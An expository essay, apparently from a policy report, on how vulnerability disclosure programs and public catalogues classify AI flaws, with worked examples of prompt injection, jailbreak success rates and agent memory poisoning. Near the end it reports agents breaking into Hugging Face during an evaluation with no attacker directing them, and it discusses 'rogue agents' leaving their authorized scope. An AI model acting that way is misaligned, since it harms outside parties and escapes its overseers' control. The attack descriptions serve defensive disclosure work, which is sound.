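Staff can call something a vulnerability only if they know which rule it breaks. In ordinary software, they can find many of the rules in the code and the manual. For example, a programmer who writes a login page has decided who should get past it. A language model learns its behavior from data, and its developers can only describe what they hope it will do. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopted CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which, like the CVE definition, includes breaches of unwritten security rules. But it warned that adapting vulnerability management to AI raised some questions that "may require a new paradigm".

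The same output can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive model card (a document that describes a model's purpose and performance), with an early Mistral model, which has a sparse card and was intended for other developers to adapt and build into their own systems. If both models insulted a user, the reply might contradict Llama 2's stated purpose, while Mistral's card might contain nothing to compare it with. A category called "insulting output" would not determine whether either reply was a flaw.

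Companies sometimes rely on unwritten expectations when they refuse reports. Piao and colleagues found seven vendors that exclude some AI issues because they result from expected model behavior. Skyscanner, a travel search company, describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". A researcher has no specification to check that against, so the company usually decides what counts as acceptable.

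### Failures happen only some of the time

A bug in ordinary code usually has the same effect whenever someone triggers it, but models make mistakes even when they work as well as expected. Cattell and colleagues point out that people know a spam filter will miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter is much more valuable. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable that a developer would treat a single one as a flaw.

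An invented example shows why a single failure is hard to interpret. Suppose that a chatbot gives a forbidden answer in a share p of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The probability of at least one forbidden answer in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. A researcher who reports one success in 100 attempts may therefore have found only the chatbot's normal error rate. But a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A category such as "jailbreaks" is incomplete without a minimum success rate, and the right minimum depends on the harm.

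*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the panel reviewing reports twice changed what counted as a valid report of the same type of attack. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The panel most often rejected reports because they gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the model failed systematically. To keep people motivated, the panel introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 rewards for systematic failures. Participants then sent so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying the $50 reward for them at the end of the first day.

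The organizers also logged every prompt and response, so nobody could make OLMo look worse by submitting only its failures. Companies that can't check a claim this way may refuse it. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that exclude AI issues for lack of reproducibility.

An attack can also look more reliable in a laboratory than it is in practice. In *Securing AI*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition. The disguise fails if the system detects the launcher in even one frame. They concluded that demonstrated attacks on AI were more useful as warnings than as viable threats. The prompt injection that Cursor had to patch shows that this conclusion has not held up well for language models.

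### Categories mix causes with effects

The vulnerability types that Piao and colleagues collected from vendors' policies include some that describe how an attack works and some that describe what it does. "Prompt injection" refers to a method, "data access" to a protection that an attacker breaks, and "harmful output" to a result.

One finding can fit several categories. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant send a customer's address to a stranger. Staff could call this prompt injection, data leakage, information disclosure or unauthorized data access. If a company excludes one of these types and accepts another, whether anyone investigates the report could depend on its label.

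Other findings fit no category. For example, the trip-booking agent's cancellations involved no attacker, so there is no attack type to name.

The organizations that maintain public classifications have the same trouble. In an April 2026 note in *Weaknesses that are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, part of a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. Reporting forms also differ in what they classify. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's form sorts reports by flaw, CISA's by impact and Mozilla's by the attacker's tactics, while CERT/CC's has no taxonomy. A researcher who sent one finding to all four would have to describe it differently each time.

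### Many weaknesses have no separate fix

In ordinary software, the fix helps define the vulnerability. If a programmer can remove a problem by changing a few lines of code, those lines show where it begins and ends. Lohn and Hoffman note that machine-learning models rarely contain a simple, localized error, because their behavior is learned from data.

Vulnerabilities are hard even to count without a fix to mark the boundary between them. Suppose a researcher finds 50 differently worded prompts that all make a chatbot reveal a secret. They could be 50 vulnerabilities, or one, or just examples of a weakness that all language models share. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that known AI weaknesses are generally independent of any particular model. They add that companies often keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders can't easily inspect the cause.

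Partial fixes can also require extensive training and make a model less accurate. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle changes to images. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kinds of changes still fooled it more than half the time. A defense against one attack can also make another easier. For example, making it harder to hide a tank from a classifier may make it easier to cause the classifier to falsely detect one.

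Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI chose to leave a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3 many times since then, but Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw can return in a later version after the developer has dealt with it.

However, companies seldom say they refuse a type of report because the flaw is impossible to patch. Piao and colleagues found only two vendors that gave this reason, compared with eight that cited a lack of demonstrable impact.

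### New abilities create new routes

A category list can also become incomplete when the product changes. Cattell and colleagues observe that prompt injection may not be a vulnerability in a basic chatbot, but developers have to guard against it once the chatbot can use someone's email or calendar. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI agents to widen the gap between established disclosure practices and what AI security needs.

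The following illustration uses invented numbers. An assistant reads six sources of untrusted input, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. It can take eight actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and it can cause five kinds of harm, such as leaking or destroying data. A route consists of one source, one action and one harm. For example, a web page might make the assistant send an email that leaks data. The number of routes is:

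6 × 8 × 5 = 240

The company then gives the assistant a memory and connects it to other companies' agents, which adds two sources of untrusted input. It also adds four actions: saving a memory, messaging another agent, running code and making a purchase. The number of routes is now:

8 × 12 × 5 = 480

Six additions doubled the number of routes, because the number of sources grew by a third and actions by half (4/3 × 3/2 = 2). If security staff had tested every route before the update, they would now have tested half of the routes.

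The count doesn't measure risk, since some of the routes may be impossible and others very unlikely. It also doesn't show that the company needs 480 categories, or even one more. Most of the routes could be forms of indirect prompt injection, which a single category would cover. One safeguard can close many routes. For example, requiring the assistant to ask before sending any email affects 8 × 5 = 40 of them. But the count leaves out longer sequences. With two actions in a row, there would be 8 × 12 × 12 × 5 = 5,760 routes.

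### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

In this illustration, the number of routes doubled while the harms stayed at five. If the company had judged reports only by harm, it would not have needed to update its policy. This is the basis of the main argument against category lists for AI.

Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view, in which how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. For example, a command may leak sensitive data through SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone's input becomes part of a database query, or by manipulating a language model. The same data are exposed either way, so the company has the same reason to act.

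In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA in 2023, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software, so companies should start with existing security practices, including CVE IDs for vulnerabilities and protection against model files that run untrusted code. Attackers will use whatever method works, so someone who wants to change a model's output might craft a deceptive input or break into the computer that runs the model. Lai and Spring therefore consider AI-specific problems important mainly when the rest of the system is already secure.

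Spring has continued to make this case. MITRE lists his session "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon 2026, a vulnerability management conference. He and a colleague, Bawa, also applied the argument to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Their *AI Red Teaming*, as its title suggests, treats the practice as an application of ordinary software testing.

MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common in most kinds of software. One example is the Cursor flaw involving git.exe, in which the editor runs a malicious program. A list of AI attack types would probably not have included this flaw, even though the harm is obvious.

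The evidence from disclosure policies is weaker than it looks. Piao and colleagues point out that 82% of vendors have no AI-specific rules. This could mean that vendors think their existing rules are enough, but the figure includes the 96 companies that have no reporting channel. Vendors also accept AI vulnerabilities more often when they describe them by the protection that an attacker breaks, but this may be because those vulnerabilities are more serious. Most companies would worry more about a stolen customer record than a rude chatbot, however they described them.

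### Which difficulties remain

If a report's eligibility depends only on harm, two of the difficulties largely disappear. Staff don't have to choose between overlapping categories, and a new way of causing a familiar harm is automatically eligible. Engineers still need to understand the attack type to fix the problem and look for similar ones, but they can do this after staff accept the report.

The lack of a specification remains a problem even for some traditional security harms. It is clear without one that a chatbot shouldn't give one customer's address to another, but the trip-booking agent's cancellations are harder to judge. The lost bookings are a loss of integrity only if the cancellations were improper, and the user presumably allowed the agent to change bookings. Whether they were improper depends on what the user and the designers wanted the agent to do. This question will come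 up more often as companies give agents more freedom.

Probability matters less for harms that are serious even if they happen only once, such as a leak of medical records, but it still matters a great deal for bias. If a hiring model gives one qualified woman a low score, this may be a random error. Only a representative sample of its decisions can show whether it generally treats women worse. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report alleging bias can rest on a biased sample.

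The argument does not make models easier to patch. Lai and Spring concede that some AI-specific problems will remain after companies adopt standard security practices. They say deceptive inputs to image classifiers are perhaps similar to older attacks in concept but different in practice. They also suggest that, because attackers can extract training data from models, a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. A company that trained a chatbot on confidential records could hardly follow that advice and keep the chatbot public.

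Early policy papers took a middle position. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommended applying existing disclosure policies to AI, but also wanted US federal cybersecurity programs to explicitly address AI's unique vulnerabilities. Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to emphasize reducing risk more than patching, and to inform users as well as vendors, because users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves.

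Bieringer and colleagues go much further and call adapting existing processes "doomed to fail", which seems too strong. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC can receive AI reports through its existing coordination platform, assign CVE IDs and alert the affected companies.

### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

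Security definitions are least useful when a model causes harm without breaking any security property. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. No attacker was involved, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. Cattell and colleagues' wider term, "flaw", could cover such incidents if the behavior was outside the model's intent and scope.

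Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure, which requires a company to state a system's intent and scope in an extended model card. The intent is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. A company might promise, for example, that its malware detector will wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless files. The scope excludes known problems that the company cannot or will not fix within the next year. The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, whereas Cattell and colleagues would judge each model against its own card.

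To report a flaw, a researcher submits example inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The company checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behavior violates the intent and falls within the scope. It can also reject a report because the sample is incomplete or biased. The researcher can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the company won't show the researcher. The proposal's "common use" clause would be open-ended about uses rather than attack types, making flaws in an unplanned use reportable once enough people use the model that way.

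The DEF CON event tested this proposal and exposed a weakness in it. Benchmark scores don't show what a model is for, so the organizers had to write new documentation for OLMo. They deliberately claimed that it supported all common uses, which gave participants plenty to report. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organizers then changed the model card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe that this substantially reduces the risk among responsible users. But the model itself did not change, and any bad legal advice it gave after that would no longer have counted as a flaw to report.

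The wider term therefore covers reports that a security definition would exclude, but whether something counts as a flaw then depends on what the designers intended. Since the company writes the card, it can reduce the number of failures that count as flaws by promising less. McGregor and colleagues describe two ways to write one. A denylist rules out the uses the company has found to be unsafe and leaves the rest open. An allowlist names the uses the company supports and treats all others as outside the model's purpose. An allowlist has the same drawback as a closed category list, because a researcher who finds a dangerous failure in an unnamed use has no promise to judge it against. McGregor and colleagues think combining a denylist with an allowlist is probably best.

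An independent panel could stop companies from using definitions to exclude flaws, but the trial did not fully test this. Representatives of OLMo's own safety program made the decisions, although volunteers helped participants argue their side. The process also relied heavily on in-person conversations, which would be hard to repeat for a product with millions of users. Cattell acknowledged in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the original paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because the process was untested.

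One advantage of inviting reports so broadly in the trial was that it led the panel to a mistake few people would have thought to put on a category list. While reviewing the reports, the panel discovered that the event's software had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter flagged a prompt, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal.

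A later proposal depends less on what a company has written down. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. Their definition draws partly on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others. The proposal and the paper both grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Carnegie Mellon University reports that participants called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. The shared reporting form FLARE-AI followed from this work.

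This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but it isn't limited to security. It also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a report just because the model card doesn't mention a use, since the researcher can argue that an implicit policy applies. But people can disagree about an implicit policy even more easily than about a written one. The form doesn't settle such disagreements, because each recipient still has to decide whether the designers should have prevented the behavior. It could also deliver reports to only a few organizations when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release in July 2026.

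## How public catalogues of AI weaknesses grow

Companies can borrow entries for their category lists from public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models. HackerOne and Bugcrowd drew on this list for their AI categories, according to Piao and colleagues. The catalogues are also incomplete, and their editors need time to describe a new attack and agree on its name. A company that copies a catalogue into a closed list will refuse some reports until the editors add the missing entries and the company copies them.

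### What the catalogues sort

NIST and MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, both catalogue attacks. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks partly by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal. In a presentation, Vassilev describes the report as "maintained annually" and asks for information on new attacks and on terms that need standardizing. The finished editions are those of 2023 and 2025, so updates have been less frequent than that.

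MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), known as ATLAS, sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how). MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique, so it can list an attack before the attack has hurt anyone. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

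One of the demonstrated techniques exploits software package names that language models make up. An attacker finds a nonexistent package that a model recommends, publishes a package under that name, and waits for people to install it. MITRE added this technique in March 2025. Many vendors refuse all reports of hallucination, so they might refuse a report of this technique, even though their customers could run an attacker's code.

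Bugcrowd uses its taxonomy to set rewards, so it gives each kind of flaw a default priority. Version 1.12 was the first to include a category for language models. Bugcrowd gave its top priority to prompt injection, careless handling of a model's output, and training data poisoning. It ranked excessive agency, in which a model has more permissions or autonomy than intended, one level lower. Bugcrowd deliberately overlapped these entries with OWASP's list, but left data leaks in an existing category, "Disclosure of Secrets". Anyone can propose changes to the taxonomy.

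Bugcrowd's definitions can mislead researchers by treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Vendors are much less willing to accept jailbreaks than other prompt injections, so a researcher could report a jailbreak under a top-priority category on the form and the vendor could still refuse it under its policy.

The other two catalogues predate the current interest in AI. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also runs, lists general kinds of weakness. The CVE Program records individual vulnerabilities in particular products, so it can record a new kind of flaw without first creating a category for it.

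| Catalogue | What one entry describes | How something new gets in |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack | NIST invites suggestions and publishes a new edition |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that an attacker uses | MITRE adds it, sometimes with outside contributors, and grades the evidence |
| OWASP top tens | One of ten leading risks | OWASP publishes a new edition, in which another entry has to make room |
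| Bugcrowd's taxonomy | A kind of flaw and its default priority | Anyone can propose a change |
| CWE | A general mistake in a product | Contributors send drafts, which working groups and MITRE edit |
| CVE | One vulnerability in a particular product | An authorized organization assigns an ID |

Inviting submissions isn't enough to keep a catalogue current. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes entries from contributors and can attach several reports to one vulnerability. Yet *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts only 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website: 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years.

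### The CWE entries of April 2026

On April 30, 2026, the CWE Program released version 4.20, which added a view for AI products and two categories to organize it. A view is a selection of entries for a particular purpose. The CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026) lists no new weaknesses in that release, so the new view and categories organize existing entries.

The view, the CWE Program's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Thirteen are ordinary software mistakes that also turn up in AI products, such as missing authorization checks and unsafe deserialization. The other four are specific to AI:

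- failing to detect or handle images, sounds or other inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system
- failing to check a generative model's output properly
- building prompts in a way that leaves a language model unable to tell a user's text from the developer's instructions
- running a model with settings that produce an "unacceptably high rate" of errors

The last of these involves no attacker. Its definition also gives no number for "unacceptably high", the same gap as in a jailbreak category that sets no minimum success rate.

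Three of the four also appear in the second category, which is meant for mistakes that are common in products without AI. Building a bad prompt for a language model doesn't fit there, because a product without AI would hardly ever do it. Either this is an error or the editors have not settled where the boundary lies.

MITRE prohibits labeling a vulnerability with the view or the AI-specific category because neither is a root cause, and it also cites "Frequent Misuse" of the category. Analysts should instead look for the specific weakness behind a flaw. CWE arranges weaknesses in a hierarchy from abstract to specific, so if the catalogue has no entry for that weakness, a broader one may still apply. An unfamiliar flaw can therefore get a vague label until someone writes a better one, whereas a company with a closed list would reject it.

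The CWE Program wrote the view for developers, teachers, researchers, and customers who want to set minimum expectations for a supplier's code. It would make a poor category list for a disclosure policy. For example, the likely mistake behind the crashing model file is an unchecked size. None of the view's 17 weaknesses describes that mistake, but the full catalogue has an entry for it, "Memory Allocation with Excessive Size Value".

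The CWE program expects to update the view frequently, and notes that much of the latest research has focused on attacks rather than the weaknesses they exploit. It also doubts that mixing instructions and data sets AI models apart from other software as much as AI researchers tend to think. CWE treats a weakness as insecure behavior, whether it comes from code, settings or training data. This supports Lai and Spring's case for treating AI as ordinary software, at least for classification.

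In October 2026 the program released version 5.0, with 16 new weaknesses and a different data format. Editors can now mark weaknesses as overlapping and attach AI-specific stages, such as training, to an entry. They also renamed categories "groupings", because people kept confusing them with classes, a level in the hierarchy.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE ID

Specialists disagree about when an AI problem qualifies for an ID from the CVE Program. The program's AI working group surveyed its members about which cases they would give an ID and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

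The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related IDs in February 2025, but in October a working group was still drafting a playbook on the subject. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft covered issues such as prompt injection and unsafe deserialization. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The board also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

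NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, similarly argues that a CVE ID for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the vulnerability lies in the framework or application that loads the model. It says most attacks on a model exploit the model's expected behavior. It considers deliberately backdoored models a possible exception, because the poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track.

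This position keeps the CVE catalogue tidy, but it leaves many AI problems without a common identifier. In *No CVE, no problem*, Keller blames the lack of a shared standard for inconsistent reporting and uneven fixes. Both sides accept that attacks on models can do harm, but they disagree about whether a catalogue of product flaws is the right place to track them.

Many suppliers assign IDs to flaws in their own products and set their own thresholds for doing so. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. A serious flaw in ChatGPT's servers may therefore never enter the catalogue, even if OpenAI accepts the report and pays for it.

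Other organizations are less strict about what receives a vulnerability ID. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, lists 32 vulnerabilities that carry CWE's label for prompt injection. Amazon assigned an ID to one of them, a flaw in its hosted coding tool Kiro Web, although it had already dealt with the problem and customers did not need to do anything. The security company VulnCheck assigned another because a product's chat assistant could be made to reveal its system prompt, which Microsoft does not count as a vulnerability.

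The labels are sometimes wrong. IBM used the prompt-injection label, weakness 1427, for a flaw in its IBM i operating system that has nothing to do with language models. The flaw is in how the system finds a code library, which matches weakness 427, "Uncontrolled Search Path Element", so someone at IBM probably typed 1427 by mistake.

### AI flaws among 128,000 records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticizes it. It sorted the records into three groups: unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. It then matched the adversarial records to the categories in NIST's 2025 report.

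Only about 2,000 of the records (1.57%) were relevant to AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 670 (0.52%) were adversarial attacks. A company that listed only the attack types in NIST's report would have left out about two-thirds of the AI-related flaws in this sample, unless its ordinary security rules covered them.

Such small shares are sensitive to classification errors. If the system had wrongly labeled 0.1% of the unrelated records as adversarial, that would have added about 126 false cases, almost a fifth of the adversarial total.

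The definition of "AI-related" matters even more. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI vulnerabilities in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's CVE records, which is more than Maugeri found in the whole sample. The security company used eight subcategories and included tools for language models, the servers that connect models to outside tools, and software for machine learning and graphics chips. By this count, AI vulnerabilities rose 34.6% in a year when all CVE records grew by 17.9%.

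Maugeri found some of NIST's attack categories underrepresented and called for more research and more detailed CVE records. But attacks in a category with few records aren't necessarily rare or unimportant. For example, extracting a model through a company's website is an attack on a hosted service, and under a policy like OpenAI's the flaw would generally get no CVE ID. So CVE records are better evidence of what suppliers agree to catalogue than of what attackers can do. A company that used them to decide which types of attack to list would leave out the same ones.

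### How long new attack types wait

Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016. According to Piao and colleagues, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that they accepted reports of such attacks in 2023.

Piao and colleagues describe a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but their main date is doubtful. In one passage they report that Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting reports of prompt injection in March 2020, and in another they give June 2020. The term came into use only in September 2022, so Asana probably published its "Special note on prompt injection" after both dates.

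Google's 2023 table allows a cleaner comparison because it listed both types of attack at once, when the term "prompt injection" was only about a year old.

Much of the seven-year delay reflects how late companies began writing rules for AI. Piao and colleagues found that 70% of the AI mentions in disclosure policies dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the AI incidents and 46% of the academic papers in their data. Many vendors were writing their first AI rules in those years and could add old and new attacks at the same time. Some may also have accepted reports of model theft earlier under their general terms. The delay for prompt injection is probably a better guide to how long vendors now take to add a new type of attack.

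CWE took longer than Google to list prompt injection. According to the revision history in CIRCL's copy of the entry, one contributor proposed an entry on March 27, 2023, and another that August, and the editors used parts of both. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024, and the AI working group contributed comments by September. The CWE Program (2024) released the entry on November 19, almost 20 months after the first proposal and five months after the main submission.

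The entry covers less than its usual name suggests. According to the guidance for analysts, a jailbreak may have a different root cause. So may a prompt built from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. A company that relied on this entry alone could still face arguments about some of the most common attacks on AI assistants.

The program has added other AI weaknesses one at a time. It added an entry on unchecked model output in July 2024, according to Cisco, which helps lead the working group, and one on model settings in September 2025 (CWE Program, 2025).

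MITRE has expanded ATLAS faster, particularly for agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 66 techniques for October 2025 and 84 for November. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. These counts partly depend on how finely the editors divide attacks, so an increase of 18 in a month doesn't mean attackers invented 18 new methods.

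The October additions included memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and uses in later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature in May 2024, about 17 months earlier. The CWE view of April 2026 still had no separate entry for these attacks.

| Attack type | Early public report | Listing | Delay |
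|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 2016 | Google's and Microsoft's policies, 2023 | About 7 years |
| Prompt injection | September 2022, under that name | Google's policy, 2023 | About 1 year |
| Prompt injection | September 2022, under that name | CWE, November 2024 | About 26 months |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | May 2024 | ATLAS, October 2025 | About 17 months |

These few cases can't establish a typical delay, and an entry in a policy serves a different purpose from one in a catalogue. Still, even the recent attacks took a year or more to be catalogued, which is a long time for a researcher whose report fits no listed category.

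A new product doesn't always need new catalogue entries. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. The team mapped the incidents to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers relied on. The mapping worked because people were attacking or misusing the agent, which is what ATLAS describes.

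### A threat with no outside attacker

The independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, with no outside attacker directing them. Public catalogues had already described parts of this threat, but most assume that someone is attacking or manipulating the AI system.

MITRE defines all 16 ATLAS tactics by what "the adversary" is trying to do. An analyst could describe the break-in this way only by treating the agents as the adversary. Bugcrowd's entry for excessive agency covers models with more autonomy than intended, but its definition still involves an attacker who exploits that autonomy.

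CWE's approach fits better because it defines a weakness as a mistake in the product, regardless of who or what exploits it. The April 2026 view included "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", with "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. That entry could apply to an agent with too much access even if nobody had manipulated it. But it describes excess permissions in general, so a company would not have learned from it to expect its agents to attack someone else.

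OWASP's top ten list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes "Rogue Agents", a category for agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. A company that had copied the list into its disclosure policy would have had a category for reports of such behavior.

A company without the entry could still have accepted the report under a suitable open-ended clause. OpenAI's agent provision, for example, does not require an attacker. If an outside researcher had found one of OpenAI's released products trying to break into another company's systems, the report could have qualified before anyone had agreed on a name for the behavior.

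## Deciding by harm instead of attack type

Under an impact test, a company judges a report by the harm it demonstrates, whatever the attack type, so it can accept attacks that nobody has named yet. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all use impact tests for AI vulnerability reports, but they measure harm differently. Google and OpenAI also exclude most jailbreaks from their public bounties, though some researchers consider jailbreaks among the most dangerous flaws an AI system can have.

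### How three companies measure harm

In its AI severity table, Microsoft grades a prompt injection by whose data or privileges the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. Data theft and privileged actions on another user's behalf are both critical, or important if the victim has to click on something. Attacks that only influence the model's output are rated lower. Microsoft applies the same scale to input perturbation, its name for adversarial examples, so classifying an attack as one or the other doesn't change its severity.

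For attacks that extract information, the grade depends mainly on how confidential the information is, but also on how much the attacker learns. If the training data are confidential, working out an unknown detail of someone's record is rated important, while confirming that the record was in the data is rated moderate. Microsoft also requires the attacker to reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but gives no number for it.

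Google went further in October 2025 and organized its new AI bounty by what an attack achieves. The table below combines SecurityWeek's descriptions with category names and some of the reward caps from Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. The amounts are the highest base rewards for flagship products such as Search, Gemini Apps and Gmail.

| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
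|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no warning that the content isn't Google's | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
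| Access control bypass | Gets around access controls to extract data | Lower |
| Unauthorized usage | Turns on server features without authorization | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently makes a service unavailable to other users | Lower |

The caps also depend on the product. For rogue actions, the cap falls to $15,000 in standard products, such as Google's coding agent Jules. For sensitive data exfiltration, it stays at $15,000 in standard products and falls to $10,000 in the lowest tier. Multipliers for quality and novelty can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000, so an unfamiliar method can increase the payment but doesn't decide eligibility.

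Google excludes prompt injection by itself from this program as a content problem, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, but it pays for attacks that use prompt injection to harm a victim. One of Google's own examples of an eligible attack is an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. Press reports that the program excludes prompt injection are therefore easy to misread.

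An impact test can therefore still contain a list, in this case of harms. A new attack method is eligible if someone uses it to change a victim's account, but a new kind of harm may not be. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* introduces the categories with the words "including, but not limited to", but it names only four of the eight, so the magazine may have used the phrase just to shorten the list.

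Researchers do not seem to have lost interest under the new rules. They had earned more than $430,000 for AI flaws by the time the program started, but Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $400,000 in rewards from a single invitation-only event in Tokyo, so the ordinary program had probably paid very little. The new program paid $390,000, according to the German technology site heise in *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The new categories may have helped, but so may the publicity and the growing number of AI features to attack.

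OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks someone else's agent to cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. For other agent actions, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" but sets no success rate. It doesn't define either adjective, though "plausible" suggests that nobody needs to have suffered the harm yet, and "material" presumably excludes trivial annoyances.

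### One finding under four sets of rules

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page about office furniture. Someone has planted text in the page that makes the assistant save a false memory that the user's office has moved. Two weeks later, the user asks the assistant to order chairs, and it sends them to the wrong address. This is a mild case of memory poisoning, one of the attacks in MITRE's catalogue.

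Prompt injection is the closest entry in Microsoft's table, but it fits imperfectly because Microsoft places it among attacks on a model's response to "individual inference requests", and a false memory also affects later requests. The impact is easier to grade. The attacker made the assistant act on another user's behalf, so the finding should be rated at least important if staff consider ordering furniture a privileged action.

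Whether the attack is critical depends on what counts as user interaction. The victim clicked on nothing suspicious but did ask for the summary and the order. Microsoft distinguishes "zero click" from "one or more clicks", which works well for email but doesn't settle whether ordinary use of an assistant counts as a click. If the researcher demonstrates only the false memory, without the misdirected order, staff could treat the attack as only influencing the model's output.

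Under its 2023 table, Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts or assets. If the assistant had shown a notice about the new memory, Google could have argued that the injection was visible. But Google also accepted injections into tools whose responses determined decisions directly affecting victims, and the choice of delivery address was such a decision. A researcher who typed the false memory into their own chat would probably have had nothing to report, because Google excluded misleading content that people produced in their own sessions.

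The second half of the demonstration is worth more under Google's 2025 categories. The false memory alone fits context manipulation, which pays at most $5,000 in a flagship product. The misdirected order lets the researcher argue that the attack caused a rogue action, which pays up to $20,000. Google has promised that a single panel will award the highest amount possible across its abuse and security rewards, which should help when a finding fits more than one category.

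Under OpenAI's rules, the finding belongs with third-party prompt injection, so the 50% threshold applies. This attack has two stages, and both have to work. If the assistant saves the false memory in 70% of attempts and then uses it in 70% of orders, the success rate of the whole attack is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

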